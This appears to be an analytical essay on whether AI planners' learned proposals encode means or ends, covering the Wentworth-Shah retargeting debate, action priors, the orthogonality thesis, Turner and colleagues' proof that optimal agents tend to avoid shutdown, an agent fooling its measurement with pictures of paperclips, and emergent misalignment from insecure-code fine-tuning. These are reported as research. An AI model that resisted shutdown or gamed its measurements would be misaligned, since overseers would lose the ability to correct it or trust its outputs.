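In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) argued against replacing planning with stored responses. A *universal plan* gives an action for every situation an agent could encounter. With *n* sensors that each read 0 or 1, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. Ginsberg asked how large an electronic circuit must be to store such a plan.

If an agent with *n* sensors only has to decide whether to act, there are 2^(2ⁿ) different plans. A circuit with *g* gates can take at most 16^g × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1) forms, because there are 16 types of gate, and each gate input and the final output can come from any gate or sensor. Different plans need different circuits, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans. By this count, most plans for 20 sensors need at least about 31,000 gates, and most plans for 40 sensors need about 15 billion. A goal-conditioned policy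 has even more entries because the goal acts like extra sensor readings, and describing the goal in 20 bits multiplies the number of entries by about a million.

Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this argument is about arbitrary functions, and useful plans are usually far from arbitrary. Ginsberg recognised that a particular plan might be much simpler, but he saw no reason to expect this for tasks such as chess, where moving one piece by a square can change the best move. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, which plays without search, shows that a fairly compact plan can be very good at chess. However, the network is only an approximation and was trained for a single goal.

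Ginsberg didn't object to preparing for all the reasonably likely situations. He argued that an agent must be able to plan again when something unlikely happens, or be permanently limited by its designers. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had suggested that one of the actions in the table could be "plan", so that the agent would use stored responses when they applied and plan otherwise. Ginsberg thought this made the table a way of storing plans the agent already had, and left open how it should find the others.

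## Do proposals encode means or ends?

A planner's proposals may favor an action because it helps with many goals or because it serves one particular goal, and the list of candidates looks much the same either way. For example, some cooks start every dinner by putting the rice on, because it takes twenty minutes and starting early helps with any dinner that includes rice. Others always think of soup first, perhaps because they like soup. When the goal changes, starting the rice will often still help, while thinking of soup first may get in the way.

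### Shared constraints or a single goal

John Wentworth and Rohin Shah, two AI alignment researchers, argued about this in the comments on Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Wentworth suggested controlling an advanced AI system by retargeting it, which means giving an existing planner a new objective while keeping its other parts. He assumed that training produces a system with a general search process and internal concepts that can express the target people want. With good enough tools for interpreting a network, researchers could then find where the network stores the search's target and replace it with their own.

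Shah doubted that the system's skill would carry over. A network that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but its success would then depend mainly on how it came up with those plans. Changing the rule that picks among the plans would not change how the network generates them.

Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be thinking of guess-and-check. Efficient searches such as A* use heuristics, and problem relaxation can produce a heuristic that works for any destination in a maze. Wentworth expected trained systems to contain general methods for producing heuristics, and heuristics that depend on the environment but not on the goal. This is plausible because the same constraints apply to most goals. Someone with a full calendar needs a free hour for a dinner, a haircut or a protest march, so looking at the calendar first narrows the search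 for all three.

Shah answered that if the whole system is one large search with one goal, he saw no reason why training would leave out heuristics that help only with that goal. If the system instead formulates subgoals and passes them to a search routine, the routine must accept many targets. But much of the skill is then in choosing the subgoals, and giving the routine a new target might not redirect that choice.

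Wentworth had in mind a system with a search routine, but he thought choosing subgoals was mostly part of the search. To plan a dinner, the routine might call itself to work out how to get eggs, and again to work out how to reach the shop. Each call has a different target, so training favours a routine that can accept any of these targets. An engineer would replace only the target of the outermost call.

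Shah accepted that a trained network could plausibly work this way, and that his point about efficiency did not clearly apply to such a network. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains and to rely less on search. The two agreed that recursive search favours reusable parts, but disagreed about how much of a real system's competence would come from that search.

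Wentworth and Shah also disagreed about whether people can be given new goals. Wentworth described a colleague who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set a website's moderation policies and shipped books abroad by Christmas. He took this as evidence that people have a search process that accepts new targets, though he thought most people mostly rely on stored responses. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with the ability to read and edit the brain. The colleague's tasks are better evidence about subgoals than about final goals, because an employee who takes on a strange task usually does so for the same reasons as any other task.

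Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could pursue other objectives, but its heuristics for recognising winning positions would be little help to a player who wanted as many pawns as possible. Since no player can have more than the eight pawns they start with, a more workable goal would be to keep as many as possible until move 40. The commenter thought that specialised heuristics multiply a planner's speed, so a retargeted system would fall far behind its specialised rivals. Others replied that a system too specialised to change goals would not be generally intelligent, and that a retargeted system could be inefficient and still good enough if competition were mild.

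### A maze with four ends

Four corridors, each three squares long, meet at a junction, forming a plus sign of 13 squares. A walker can try to move north, south, east or west, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. Every task is to reach the far end of one corridor.

One planner has solved all four tasks and averages the solutions, so it gives each direction a probability equal to the share of tasks for which it is right. In the middle of the west corridor, three of the four tasks require going east towards the junction, so east gets 3/4 and west gets 1/4. At the junction, each direction gets 1/4. At the west end, east gets probability 1, because a walker whose goal is the west end has already arrived. Another planner has trained only on reaching the east end. At every step, it gives the right move for that task a probability of 97% and each other move 1%.

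The table shows how many draws each planner needs, on average, to find the shortest route.

| Proposals | West end to junction | Junction to east end | Junction to north end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Averaged over all four ends | 1.8 | 64 | 64 |
| Trained on the east end only | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 million |

With the averaged habits, the walker gets from the west end to the junction in more than half of all attempts, because the routes to the other three ends all pass through it. Beyond the junction, the habits are no better than blind search, because in any corridor most tasks would require the walker to go back toward the junction.

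Averaging makes proposals neutral only among the goals being averaged. If 97 of 100 past goals had been at the east end and one at each of the other three ends, the averaged probabilities at the junction would be 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The planner would again need a million draws to get from the junction to the north end.

A planner can also learn its way around the whole maze with a single final goal. Suppose the goal is always the east end, which is locked, and the key is at a different one of the other ends each time. The planner then has to learn the routes to all four ends. This supports Wentworth's argument from recursion, because the range of proposals depends on the variety of subgoals in training. But the planner gets no such practice in reaching places that never hold a key, which suggests that a new final goal will be easy to adopt if it resembles an old subgoal and hard otherwise.

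### Habits learned across many tasks

Robotics researchers call proposals of this kind action priors. In *What good are actions?*, Rosman and Ramamoorthy (2012) took the best policies for many tasks in the same set of states and used them to steer a learner away from less useful actions. Rosman's later thesis, *Learning Domain Abstractions for Long Lived Robots* (2014), defines these priors as Dirichlet distributions, which in practice means keeping a count for each action. If every count starts at one, the four maze tasks would give these probabilities in the middle of the west corridor: 4/8 for east, 2/8 for west and 1/8 for each wall. The walker would still try every move occasionally, in case a new task needed it.

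Rosman reports that robots with such priors learned new tasks considerably faster than robots starting from scratch, mainly because they lost less in early, unguided exploration. Averaged habits should help most at this stage, because they can stop a learner from walking into walls while it finds out where it needs to go. *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics* (2021) similarly builds a prior from tasks that a robot has already solved, as an alternative to expensive expert demonstrations.

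Averaging single moves loses useful knowledge. From the west end, a planner that picked one of the other three ends at random and followed its whole route would reach the north end once in three attempts. A planner using the averaged moves would reach it about once in 114. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* defines its priors over whole sequences of behaviour. A designer can choose which aspects to constrain, such as low-level skills or high-level goals, so the same method can encode means, ends or both.

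A prior can also take the goal as an input. *Goal-Based Action Priors* (Abel, Hershkowitz and colleagues, 2015) uses the robot's current goal as well as its state to prune irrelevant actions. In the maze, a planner with such a prior could drop three of the four directions at the junction once it was given the destination. Its proposals would then depend heavily on the goal without favouring any particular goal.

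### Why many goals share the same means

The junction is useful because several ends are easy to reach from it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, most goals favour actions that keep options open.

Suppose an agent stands between two one-way doors. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a hall with two rooms. The agent will stay forever in the room it picks, and it tries to maximize its average reward over time, so only the rewards of the three rooms matter. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the rooms, and in four of them the best room is behind the right door.

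The general proof pairs up reward functions. Suppose every option the agent has after going left has a matching option on the right. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right better. Going right is therefore better under at least as many arrangements of rewards as going left. If the right side also has an extra option that is best for some reward function, the two counts can't be equal in every case.

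Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which they represent as a state the agent can't leave. If the agent could instead stay in any of a thousand other states, all with different rewards, shutdown gives the highest average reward in at most one of every 1,001 ways to assign the rewards to the states. For the same reason, an agent in Pac-Man would usually avoid dying, even though most of the reward functions counted are very different from the game's score.

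The theorem applies only to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe. The symmetry it requires can fail in irregular environments. The shutdown result concerns long-run average reward, and describes where an agent tends to end up, not which route it takes. In one of the paper's examples, moving to a state with more power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the count gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, while designers usually try to choose a good one.

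This gives Wentworth some support. A planner that learned good policies for a wide range of goals would probably learn to propose actions that keep options open, which could usually help with a new goal, though not with one that required the planner to shut itself down. But the theorem compares the best policies for different goals, while Shah worries about what a planner learns when it is trained on only one. Shah co-authored the paper, and its result is compatible with his objection.

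### One policy fits many goals

Suppose the maze walker follows the averaged habits, with no goal and no selection. In the long run it spends 35% of its time at the junction, another 46% on the four squares next to it, and less than 4% at the four ends. Someone watching might conclude that the junction is the walker's goal, although no task ever had it as a goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone always leaves room for such mistakes. They describe an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. For a cook who always makes soup, at least three pairs fit perfectly:

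- The cook gets a reward of 1 for making soup and 0 for anything else, and picks the action with the highest reward.
- The cook gets −1 for making soup and 0 for anything else, and picks the action with the lowest reward.
- The cook gets no reward from anything, and makes soup whatever the reward.

The same construction works for any policy. Watching the cook for longer or in other kitchens wouldn't distinguish the three pairs, because they all predict the same action in every situation.

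Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits also determines the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The strange pairs need only a few more lines than the policy does, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible account of the cook's tastes and mistakes is likely to be longer. Reversing the sign of the reward in that account, along with the planner's response to it, produces an opposite account of almost the same length.

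The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about the reward or the planner that observing behaviour cannot supply. The formula for recovering a reward from a policy before and after reinforcement learning relies on one such assumption, that training found the optimal policy.

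A planner's designers can tell more about its goals than an observer can, because they can read the objective in the code. But the proposals are learned, so the designers can't tell from the code what those proposals favour.

### Tests that can narrow it down

Even if researchers can't find a unique description of the planner's objective, they can still learn what will happen when the goal changes. One test is to give the planner many new objectives, keep the old proposals, and count the draws it needs for each. From the junction, a planner using the averaged habits needs the same number of draws for every end of the maze. The planner trained on the east end needs about a million times as many draws for the north end as for the east end, a difference of about 20 bits. Since the routes are equally long, the difference must come from the proposals.

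Difficulty in planning for a new objective does not prove that the proposals encode an end, because a habit of turning east would also make it harder to plan a route west. A better test would compare two new objectives that require equally unfamiliar actions, only one of which undermines the old goal. If the planner found good plans much more easily for the objective that left the old goal untouched, this would suggest that its proposals favour an outcome as well as familiar actions. The experiments on transfer between robot tasks did not separate these possibilities, since their new goals differed from the old ones in both the outcome and the actions required.

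Researchers can also turn off selection and watch the policy act, but watching it in only one setting can be misleading, as the walker at the junction shows. They can learn more by moving the old target. Suppose a robot learned to collect a coin that was always at the east end, and the coin is now in view at the south end. A robot that goes south has learned something about coins, while one that goes east may have learned only a direction. Some strange pair of planner and reward will fit either result, but the result still helps predict what the robot will do next.

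### What comes to mind for people

Psychologists have run a similar test on people. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had just had dental surgery. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner to cook, avoiding seeds, moist food and anything that needed a lot of chewing. Afterwards they listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each food in general and how well it suited the situation.

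Of the foods that came to mind for the 185 people analysed, 66% scored above the middle of the scale for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability, 49% scored above the middle and 33% below. When the analysis included both ratings, general liking predicted whether a food came to mind much better than suitability did. From nine experiments with 3,972 people, Morris and colleagues conclude that people propose options using stored averages of past value, then choose among them based on what the present situation requires.

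They also use a simulation to show why this can be efficient. An agent has a thousand possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action for the present situation takes one unit, and carrying one out takes 25. The agent can evaluate every action and carry out the best one once, or rely only on stored values and act 41 times. When the stored values were imperfect guides, the most successful agents drew between 2 and 12 candidates and evaluated only those. Drawing candidates using stored values also worked much better than drawing them at random.

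The experiment shows that old values continue to shape people's proposals after the goal has changed. These values need not reflect an option's usefulness as a means. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, distinguish an option's intrinsic value, the pleasure of doing it, from its extrinsic value in achieving some goal. Yoga can have both, since it is relaxing and improves flexibility. A favourite food comes to mind at least partly because of its taste, which people usually enjoy for its own sake. Human proposals therefore seem to contain traces of ends, even when the person chooses something else.

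The evidence is limited because people may forget options they rejected quickly, and because the researchers had to estimate the probability of a food coming to mind without knowing which foods each person could have thought of. Suitability also had some effect on what came to mind, perhaps because people searched their memories for dry or crisp foods. The dental example deliberately separates liking from suitability, and Morris and colleagues expect the two to agree more often in everyday decisions.

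### Preferences in language models

A researcher can sample a language model's answers directly, with no search or checker to select among them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

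The model's other answers also changed, which suggests that it learned more than how to write insecure code. One explanation is that training made the model more likely to write as a malicious person would, with the aims such a person would have. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model's normal behaviour. If depth is measured by how much training it takes to redirect a model to other aims, the change was fairly shallow.

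The figure of 20% depends on the choice of questions, and most of the model's answers were still normal. Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that models trained on insecure code often give incoherent answers, which makes their apparent aims harder to interpret. But incoherence can't explain the whole effect, because when they trained models on other material, such as bad medical advice, up to 40% of answers were misaligned and nearly all were coherent.

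Other researchers have looked for stable preferences in models without special training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that a single scale of value fitted larger models' choices better than smaller ones'. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the values models express can change with the format of the question, so a forced choice may suggest a preference where there is none. Even stable choices between supplied outcomes would not show which plans a model proposes when nobody supplies the options. In people, at least, liking an option has more influence on whether it comes to mind than on whether they choose it.

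## Does this weaken the argument that any goal can be joined to any intelligence?

Written out as premises, the oracle construction looks like this:

1. A system can predict outcomes well without having any goal.
2. Any objective that a computer can calculate can score those predictions.
3. A general search procedure can use the scores to find an action that does well.
4. Therefore, for any such objective, there can be an intelligent agent that pursues it.

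The premise about prediction holds up fairly well. A predictor trained on one policy's experience will be less accurate about actions the policy avoids, so it will serve some goals better than others, but this doesn't give it a goal. The premise about scoring is close to true by definition. Armstrong applies it only to goals that an agent can measure, and in a footnote he sets aside the problem of how a symbol inside a machine comes to stand for something in the world. An agent that counts paperclips by its predictor's labels will pursue whatever gets that label, even if it isn't a paperclip.

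The main problem is the premise about search. For every criterion X, there can be a system that generates a range of actions, predicts their consequences and selects among them using X, but those actions may include none that are good by X. Someone can therefore deny the orthogonality thesis and still accept that such systems are possible. Yudkowsky claimed otherwise in a comment on Armstrong's *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012), where he wrote that anyone who denies the thesis must think building such a system is "mysteriously impossible" for nearly every X.

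A planner that can make a million predictions will almost certainly solve the ten-step problem if its proposals pick the right option half the time at each step. If it is given a new objective for which its proposals are no better than random, it will succeed in only about one in 10,000 attempts, even with the same predictor, search procedure and computing power. Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals effectively in varied situations. By that standard, the new objective has made the planner less intelligent. Defining intelligence by the predictor and search procedure alone would preserve the premise, but then a highly intelligent agent might almost never achieve its goals.

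*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* separates two ways of solving problems. Direct optimisation works on each new problem from scratch, as the idealised agent AIXI does. Amortised optimisation trains a network on a collection of past solutions, which takes a lot of computation at first but little for each new answer. The paper also claims that the limits on direct optimisation in rich environments come from computational complexity, so better algorithms won't remove them. One reply there is that humans are good at direct optimisation when they want to be, and that MuZero does it using learned parts. MuZero is a mixed example, though, since its search depends heavily on its learned policy.

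### An agent for every goal exists

For each of the ten billion plans in the ten-step problem, there is a possible agent that proposes that plan first. It only has to store the 33.2 bits that identify the plan. The agent exists in the sense that a mathematical object exists, even if nobody could find out which bits to store. The weakest form of the orthogonality thesis only requires agents to exist in this sense, so evidence about the difficulty of search hardly affects it.

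AIXI supports the same conclusion. It needs no proposals or stored answers, and its reward signal can be anything. But it can pursue only goals that are functions of its own sensory data, so Armstrong's supercomputer outside the universe is a better example for goals about the outside world.

Neither agent could be built, and Armstrong knows this is a weakness. He therefore imagines an AIXI-like agent whose task is to design and train an AI small enough to exist in our world and as effective as possible at some goal G. If the designer would succeed, the small AI is possible, even though its designer isn't. This answers the objection about proposals well, because a designer with unlimited computing power could work out excellent proposals for G and store them in the small AI.

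However, the best agent of a given size may be bad at its goal. Ginsberg showed by counting circuits that most conceivable tables of responses don't fit into a small machine. For a goal like controlling a cryptographic hash, the best small agent might do no better than chance. Making paperclips is different because people already do it, and human brains can hold the ideas it requires.

Armstrong also lists what someone must believe to deny that an efficient agent with goal G can exist. They must believe that no pattern of reinforcement learning could ever produce one, and that a human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. These are very strong claims, and the objection about proposals doesn't depend on them, since it requires only that good proposals be hard to find for some goals.

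If the thesis is only about what can exist, it may seem too obvious to defend. The computer engineer Wei Dai, replying to Yudkowsky, asked whom its supporters were arguing against, since he doubted that any AI researcher thought diverse goals impossible even with unlimited computing power. According to a comment on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, the thesis was a response to the once surprisingly popular view that a smarter AI would necessarily be good, because it would be smart enough to figure out what is right. Armstrong cites a 2013 paper by A. Kornai that starts from a philosophical argument of this kind, that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Showing that one counterexample could exist is enough to refute a claim about every possible agent.

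Readers can easily take the thesis to mean more than that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that the word "orthogonal" suggests that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, which is a much stronger claim. It also argues that Armstrong's paper has the same ambiguity. Armstrong claims that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals of agents that people could build, and the existence of AIXI can't establish that.

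### Can every goal be pursued equally efficiently?

Yudkowsky's strong form compares an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake with one that makes them for pay. Both need ideas for making paperclips, so a shortage of good proposals would hold them back equally. Yudkowsky also counts the whole search for external actions that achieve a goal as part of the goal's inherent difficulty. The strong form therefore remains true even if good proposals for a goal are very hard to find.

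This is a fair reply, but it leaves open how agents with *different* goals compare. The 95% test that Yudkowsky proposed to Christiano compares a paperclip maximiser with agents whose goals may make good proposals much easier to learn, so the difficulty of getting good proposals matters under that test.

A learner gets feedback sooner for some goals than for others. Suppose that learning good proposals takes a thousand scored attempts, one after another. If each result arrives within a minute, the learner needs less than a day. If each takes a year, it needs a thousand years. A good outcome predictor could shorten this for any goal by letting the learner practise on predicted results. This is probably the best reason to expect learning to be about equally hard for every goal. But practising for distant goals requires accurate predictions about the distant future, which are the hardest for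 learned predictors to make.

Some goals also have more useful data available than others. People have written far more about feeding guests than about making wallpaper paste, so a language model will probably have better suggestions for a cook than for a paper hanger. This difference comes from what people happened to care about, and making paste may be no harder than making dinner. Since Yudkowsky's thesis covers the whole space of possible designs, gaps in the existing data don't refute it, though they do affect which agents are easy to build first.

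Yudkowsky himself says that it would contradict the strong form of the thesis if an agent had special trouble making sure that it keeps pursuing its goal. He reports that Christiano gives significant probability to a case of this kind, though it is not Christiano's leading hypothesis. In that case, only some objectives could remain stable in powerful agents with limited computing power, for example because only direct functions of sensory data allow adequate supervision when the agent retrains its own parts.

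An agent that keeps improving its proposals needs a training signal that represents its goal. A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as a number, but an agent that wants paperclips in distant factories has to infer how many there are, and training would build its errors into its proposals. If the proposals drifted away from the goal as a result, agents with goals about the outside world would have a disadvantage that reward-seeking agents avoid, but nobody has shown that this would happen.

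Yudkowsky replies that researchers already have formal designs for agents that can modify themselves and keep their goals, and that all of these designs allow a free choice of objective. As of 2017, the most recent designs needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reason about. If the growth were exactly 2^(2ⁿ), a statement of size 10 would require about 10³⁰⁸ steps. He argues that a critic must believe such designs can become efficient for some objectives but never for others.

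A critic could make the weaker objection that some goals are much less efficient to pursue than others. A practical design would have to replace nearly all of the formal designs' computation with shortcuts, such as learned proposals. These shortcuts might be available for every goal but take a thousand times more computation for some than for others. The formal designs don't include the shortcuts, so they can't settle the question of efficiency.

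### Replacing the objective in a finished system

The objection is strongest against the claim that engineers can replace a capable planner's objective and get an equally capable planner for the new goal. When the new goal requires different actions, proposals that strongly favour the old ones can be worse than no proposals.

Wei Dai asked in a 2012 reply to Yudkowsky what would follow if the only practical ways to build a superintelligence severely limited its goals. Developers might have to use evolutionary methods, or upload the smartest humans and let them modify themselves, while general-purpose planners remained uncompetitive until a superintelligence existed. His scenario now looks too pessimistic about general-purpose tools, because language models and goal-conditioned policies accept a wide range of tasks. But those tools rely heavily on learned proposals, so his question about which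 goals they serve well remains relevant.

Another commenter in the same discussion gave a case where replacement works. Software for mapping a building and tracking a robot's position in it is useful both for a robot that rescues people and for one that hunts them down. The goals are morally opposite, but both robots must search rooms and find people, so they use nearly all the same means. How well proposals transfer depends on this overlap, and we can infer very little about it from how much the goals differ morally.

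### Retargeting the training instead

Engineers who can't retarget a trained policy may still be able to retarget the procedure that produced it. They could keep the network design and the search method, put in a new objective and train again. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way. If the procedure works for any objective, even highly specialised proposals don't weaken the argument, because each goal gets its own.

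This reply is strong, and it recovers much of what the oracle construction was supposed to provide. But it works only if the new objective gives the learner something to learn from. When the objective counted correct steps, five rounds of training on the best of ten plans solved the ten-step problem from a blind start. With a thousand groups of ten in each round, that takes 50,000 predictions. If the objective gave credit only for complete success, the best plan and the training procedure would be the same, but only about one in 200,000 runs of 50,000 predictions would include a success.

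Engineers can often help by rewarding partial progress, starting with easier versions of the task or providing worked examples. Each of these requires knowledge of the particular goal, so the procedure is less general than it first appears. Retraining can also be slow and expensive, and an organisation that has to retrain for every goal doesn't have a planner that accepts any goal while running.

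Training a system on an objective is also different from giving it that objective as a final goal. Armstrong acknowledges that designers may fail to instil the goal they intended, or instil it exactly and then realise they wanted something else. A retargetable procedure makes it plausible that engineers can produce competence at many tasks, but it is weaker evidence that they can choose what the resulting agent would pursue in new situations.

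### Does Armstrong's questioner beg the question?

Armstrong argues earlier in his paper that human-level AIs could have a very wide range of goals, and he uses the oracle to extend this claim to superintelligent AIs. The AI that questions the oracle can therefore already be a competent agent with goal G. This would assume most of the answer if the construction had to show on its own that a predictor can be turned into an agent with any goal.

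On this reading, the argument isn't circular, but it depends on how likely the questioner's own ideas are to work. Asking the oracle a million questions can raise the questioner's chance of finding a good plan by at most a factor of a million. If one in a thousand of its ideas for achieving G would work, it will almost certainly find one. If only one in a trillion would work, it will find one in about one of every million such attempts, and the combined system will not behave like a superintelligence with goal G. The construction therefore succeeds for goals that human-level ideas are occasionally good enough to achieve. Those may include most goals people care about, but Armstrong meant his conclusion to cover more goals than that.

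### People who pursue someone else's goals

Armstrong also draws evidence from people. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard on almost anything the gunman wants, and the gun doesn't change how intelligent they are. Employees do something similar for money when they assemble cars, walk dogs or write emotional press releases they don't agree with.

Armstrong proposes building the threatened agent and the one threatening it into a single AI. One part would be a human-level agent that cares above all about survival, and the other would measure progress towards a goal and punish or erase the agent if it failed. The second part doesn't need to be clever, since it only has to tell whether the goal is being met. Armstrong concludes that such an AI could have any goal that this part can measure. He adds that if the threatened agent were anything like a human, it would soon adopt the goal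 as its own, as hostages sometimes come to sympathise with their captors.

People's competence at assigned tasks is good evidence that their proposals aren't tied to a single final goal. In everyday life they learn to travel, bargain, read instructions and ask for help, and these skills serve an employer's purposes as well as their own. An employer can fairly easily redirect a person's activities by offering a salary.

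But employers mostly assign tasks that somebody already knows how to do, and they often pay for years of training first. Threatening an average chemist would make them try harder to find a cure, but it wouldn't give them the idea for the right molecule. People's old preferences also keep shaping which ideas come to mind, as in the dental experiment by Morris and colleagues.

The threatened agent would also have a reason to satisfy the measurement instead of the goal, just as strong selection favours answers that a reward model overrates. If the measuring part counted paperclips through a camera, the agent might show it pictures of paperclips. Armstrong's restriction to measurable goals therefore excludes more than he suggests, because the measurement must stay accurate while an intelligent agent tries to get around it.

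### Possible does not mean easy

Bostrom anticipated part of this dispute in a footnote, where he distinguished logical possibility from practical ease. Because of that caveat, his thesis is compatible with every experiment on learned proposals, but the thesis alone is not evidence that a finished system would accept a new goal without losing competence.

In the main text, Bostrom claims that it would be easier to create an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, calculates digits of pi or maximises paperclips than one with human-like values. This is plausible for the objective, since a program can calculate digits of pi from a short formula, while nobody knows how to write down what people value.

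A goal that is easy to specify may be hard to generate good proposals for. Calculating pi is easy to specify, and proposals are easy to obtain because good algorithms already exist. A developer might also find it easy to write an objective for counting every grain of sand on Boracay, but hard to obtain proposals, because the task would require new machines, money and permission to dig up the beach, and no one has left a record of how to do it. Human values might present the opposite problem, since people have left an enormous record of attempts to raise children, settle quarrels and cure diseases. Good proposals for achieving human ends don't make those ends easier to specify, and the planner still needs an evaluator to choose among the proposals.

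### Between independence and convergence

*The Obliqueness Thesis* (Taylor, 2024) holds that agents tend to change their values as they become more intelligent, without all ending up with the same ones. It also holds that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed. It rejects both the strong form of orthogonality, in which goals and intelligence are independent, and what Taylor calls diagonality, in which final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

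Taylor objects to arguments from ideal agents because perfect reasoning is computationally intractable in complex environments. Starting from such an agent assumes extreme intelligence, but the thesis is supposed to cover other levels too. This objection generalizes the complaint that AIXI never has to decide which actions to consider.

Taylor takes strong orthogonality to imply that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a description of its goal. Values that reuse parts of the mind's existing structure would need less extra description, so some combinations of mind and goal are more natural than others. For example, a planner with a detailed understanding of flavour needs only a short addition to want tasty dinners. Learned proposals strengthen this point when computing time is limited. Given enough time, a short program could calculate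 proposals for a new goal from its predictor and objective, but a fast agent must already have much of the result stored.

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can substitute for each other. One cook thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a critic will come to dinner and cares twice as much about the meal if the critic comes. Another thinks the chance is one in two and cares equally either way. The first cook's weights on the two cases are 1/3 × 2 and 2/3 × 1, and the second's are both 1/2. Each cook weights the cases equally, so they will always choose the same dinner. Taylor infers that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do too.

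Taylor rightly considers this argument weaker than the one about ideal agents, because it concerns only what an observer can tell from behaviour. If a planner's objective is written in separate code, the planner's predictions can improve without changing that objective.

Yudkowsky makes the same exchange of beliefs for values in his story about the aliens, where he asks readers to imagine a strange belief, that paperclips bring wealth, instead of a strange desire. Taylor basically accepts that people would then make paperclips, but notes that smarter people would revise their views about what the aliens would reward and what counts as a paperclip, so their pursuit of paperclips would change as they learned more.

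Learned proposals don't divide neatly into knowledge and preferences. When a cook thinks of soup first, the habit may reflect facts about kitchens, an old liking for soup, or both, and more training changes the mixture. This supports Taylor's claim about how minds are organised. It gives less support to the claim that values change with intelligence, because experiments on planners usually keep the objective fixed and measure how well the system achieves it. That claim has stronger support when a trained policy acts without a separate evaluator, because changing its proposals through retraining also changes what it pursues.

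Taylor guesses that values and intelligence are three degrees from diagonal, which would make them almost fully dependent on each other, but admits that it is unclear what this angle measures. No experiment on proposals could test the guess until someone defines the angle.

### The goals in the proposals may be bad ones

Evidence against orthogonality doesn't by itself show that intelligent systems will have good goals. Proposals can favour particular goals without favouring benign ones, and a limit on which goals are possible may exclude the ones we want.

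Armstrong distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could fail for superintelligences that humans design. *Incompleteness* means that none of them could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence* means that all of them would have one of a small set of goals. The evidence about proposals somewhat supports a practical version of incompleteness, since some goals may require too many resources to reach with the methods developers have. Armstrong says that his arguments work less well against incompleteness than against convergence. Neither claim implies that the remaining goals are good or bad.

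Christiano thought that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news, perhaps very bad. If the thesis failed, he thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that couldn't be combined with high intelligence. For example, if agents could reliably pursue only simple functions of their sensory data, developers could build powerful reward seekers but not powerful agents that cared about people.

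Armstrong points out that if every superintelligence inevitably adopted the true moral code, its creators could do nothing to prevent this. Someone who trusts the code may be happy with that, but that inability to intervene would be a disaster if systems converged on something else. In a comment on Taylor's essay, Wei Dai argues that alignment matters as much as before as long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values and only some of those values match ours or what ours should be.

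In language models, learned proposals can serve many different goals. The training text comes from people who wanted to help, sell, win arguments, deceive and take revenge, and a model that predicts this text well must be able to suggest what each of them would do next. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on insecure code brought out some of the worse suggestions.
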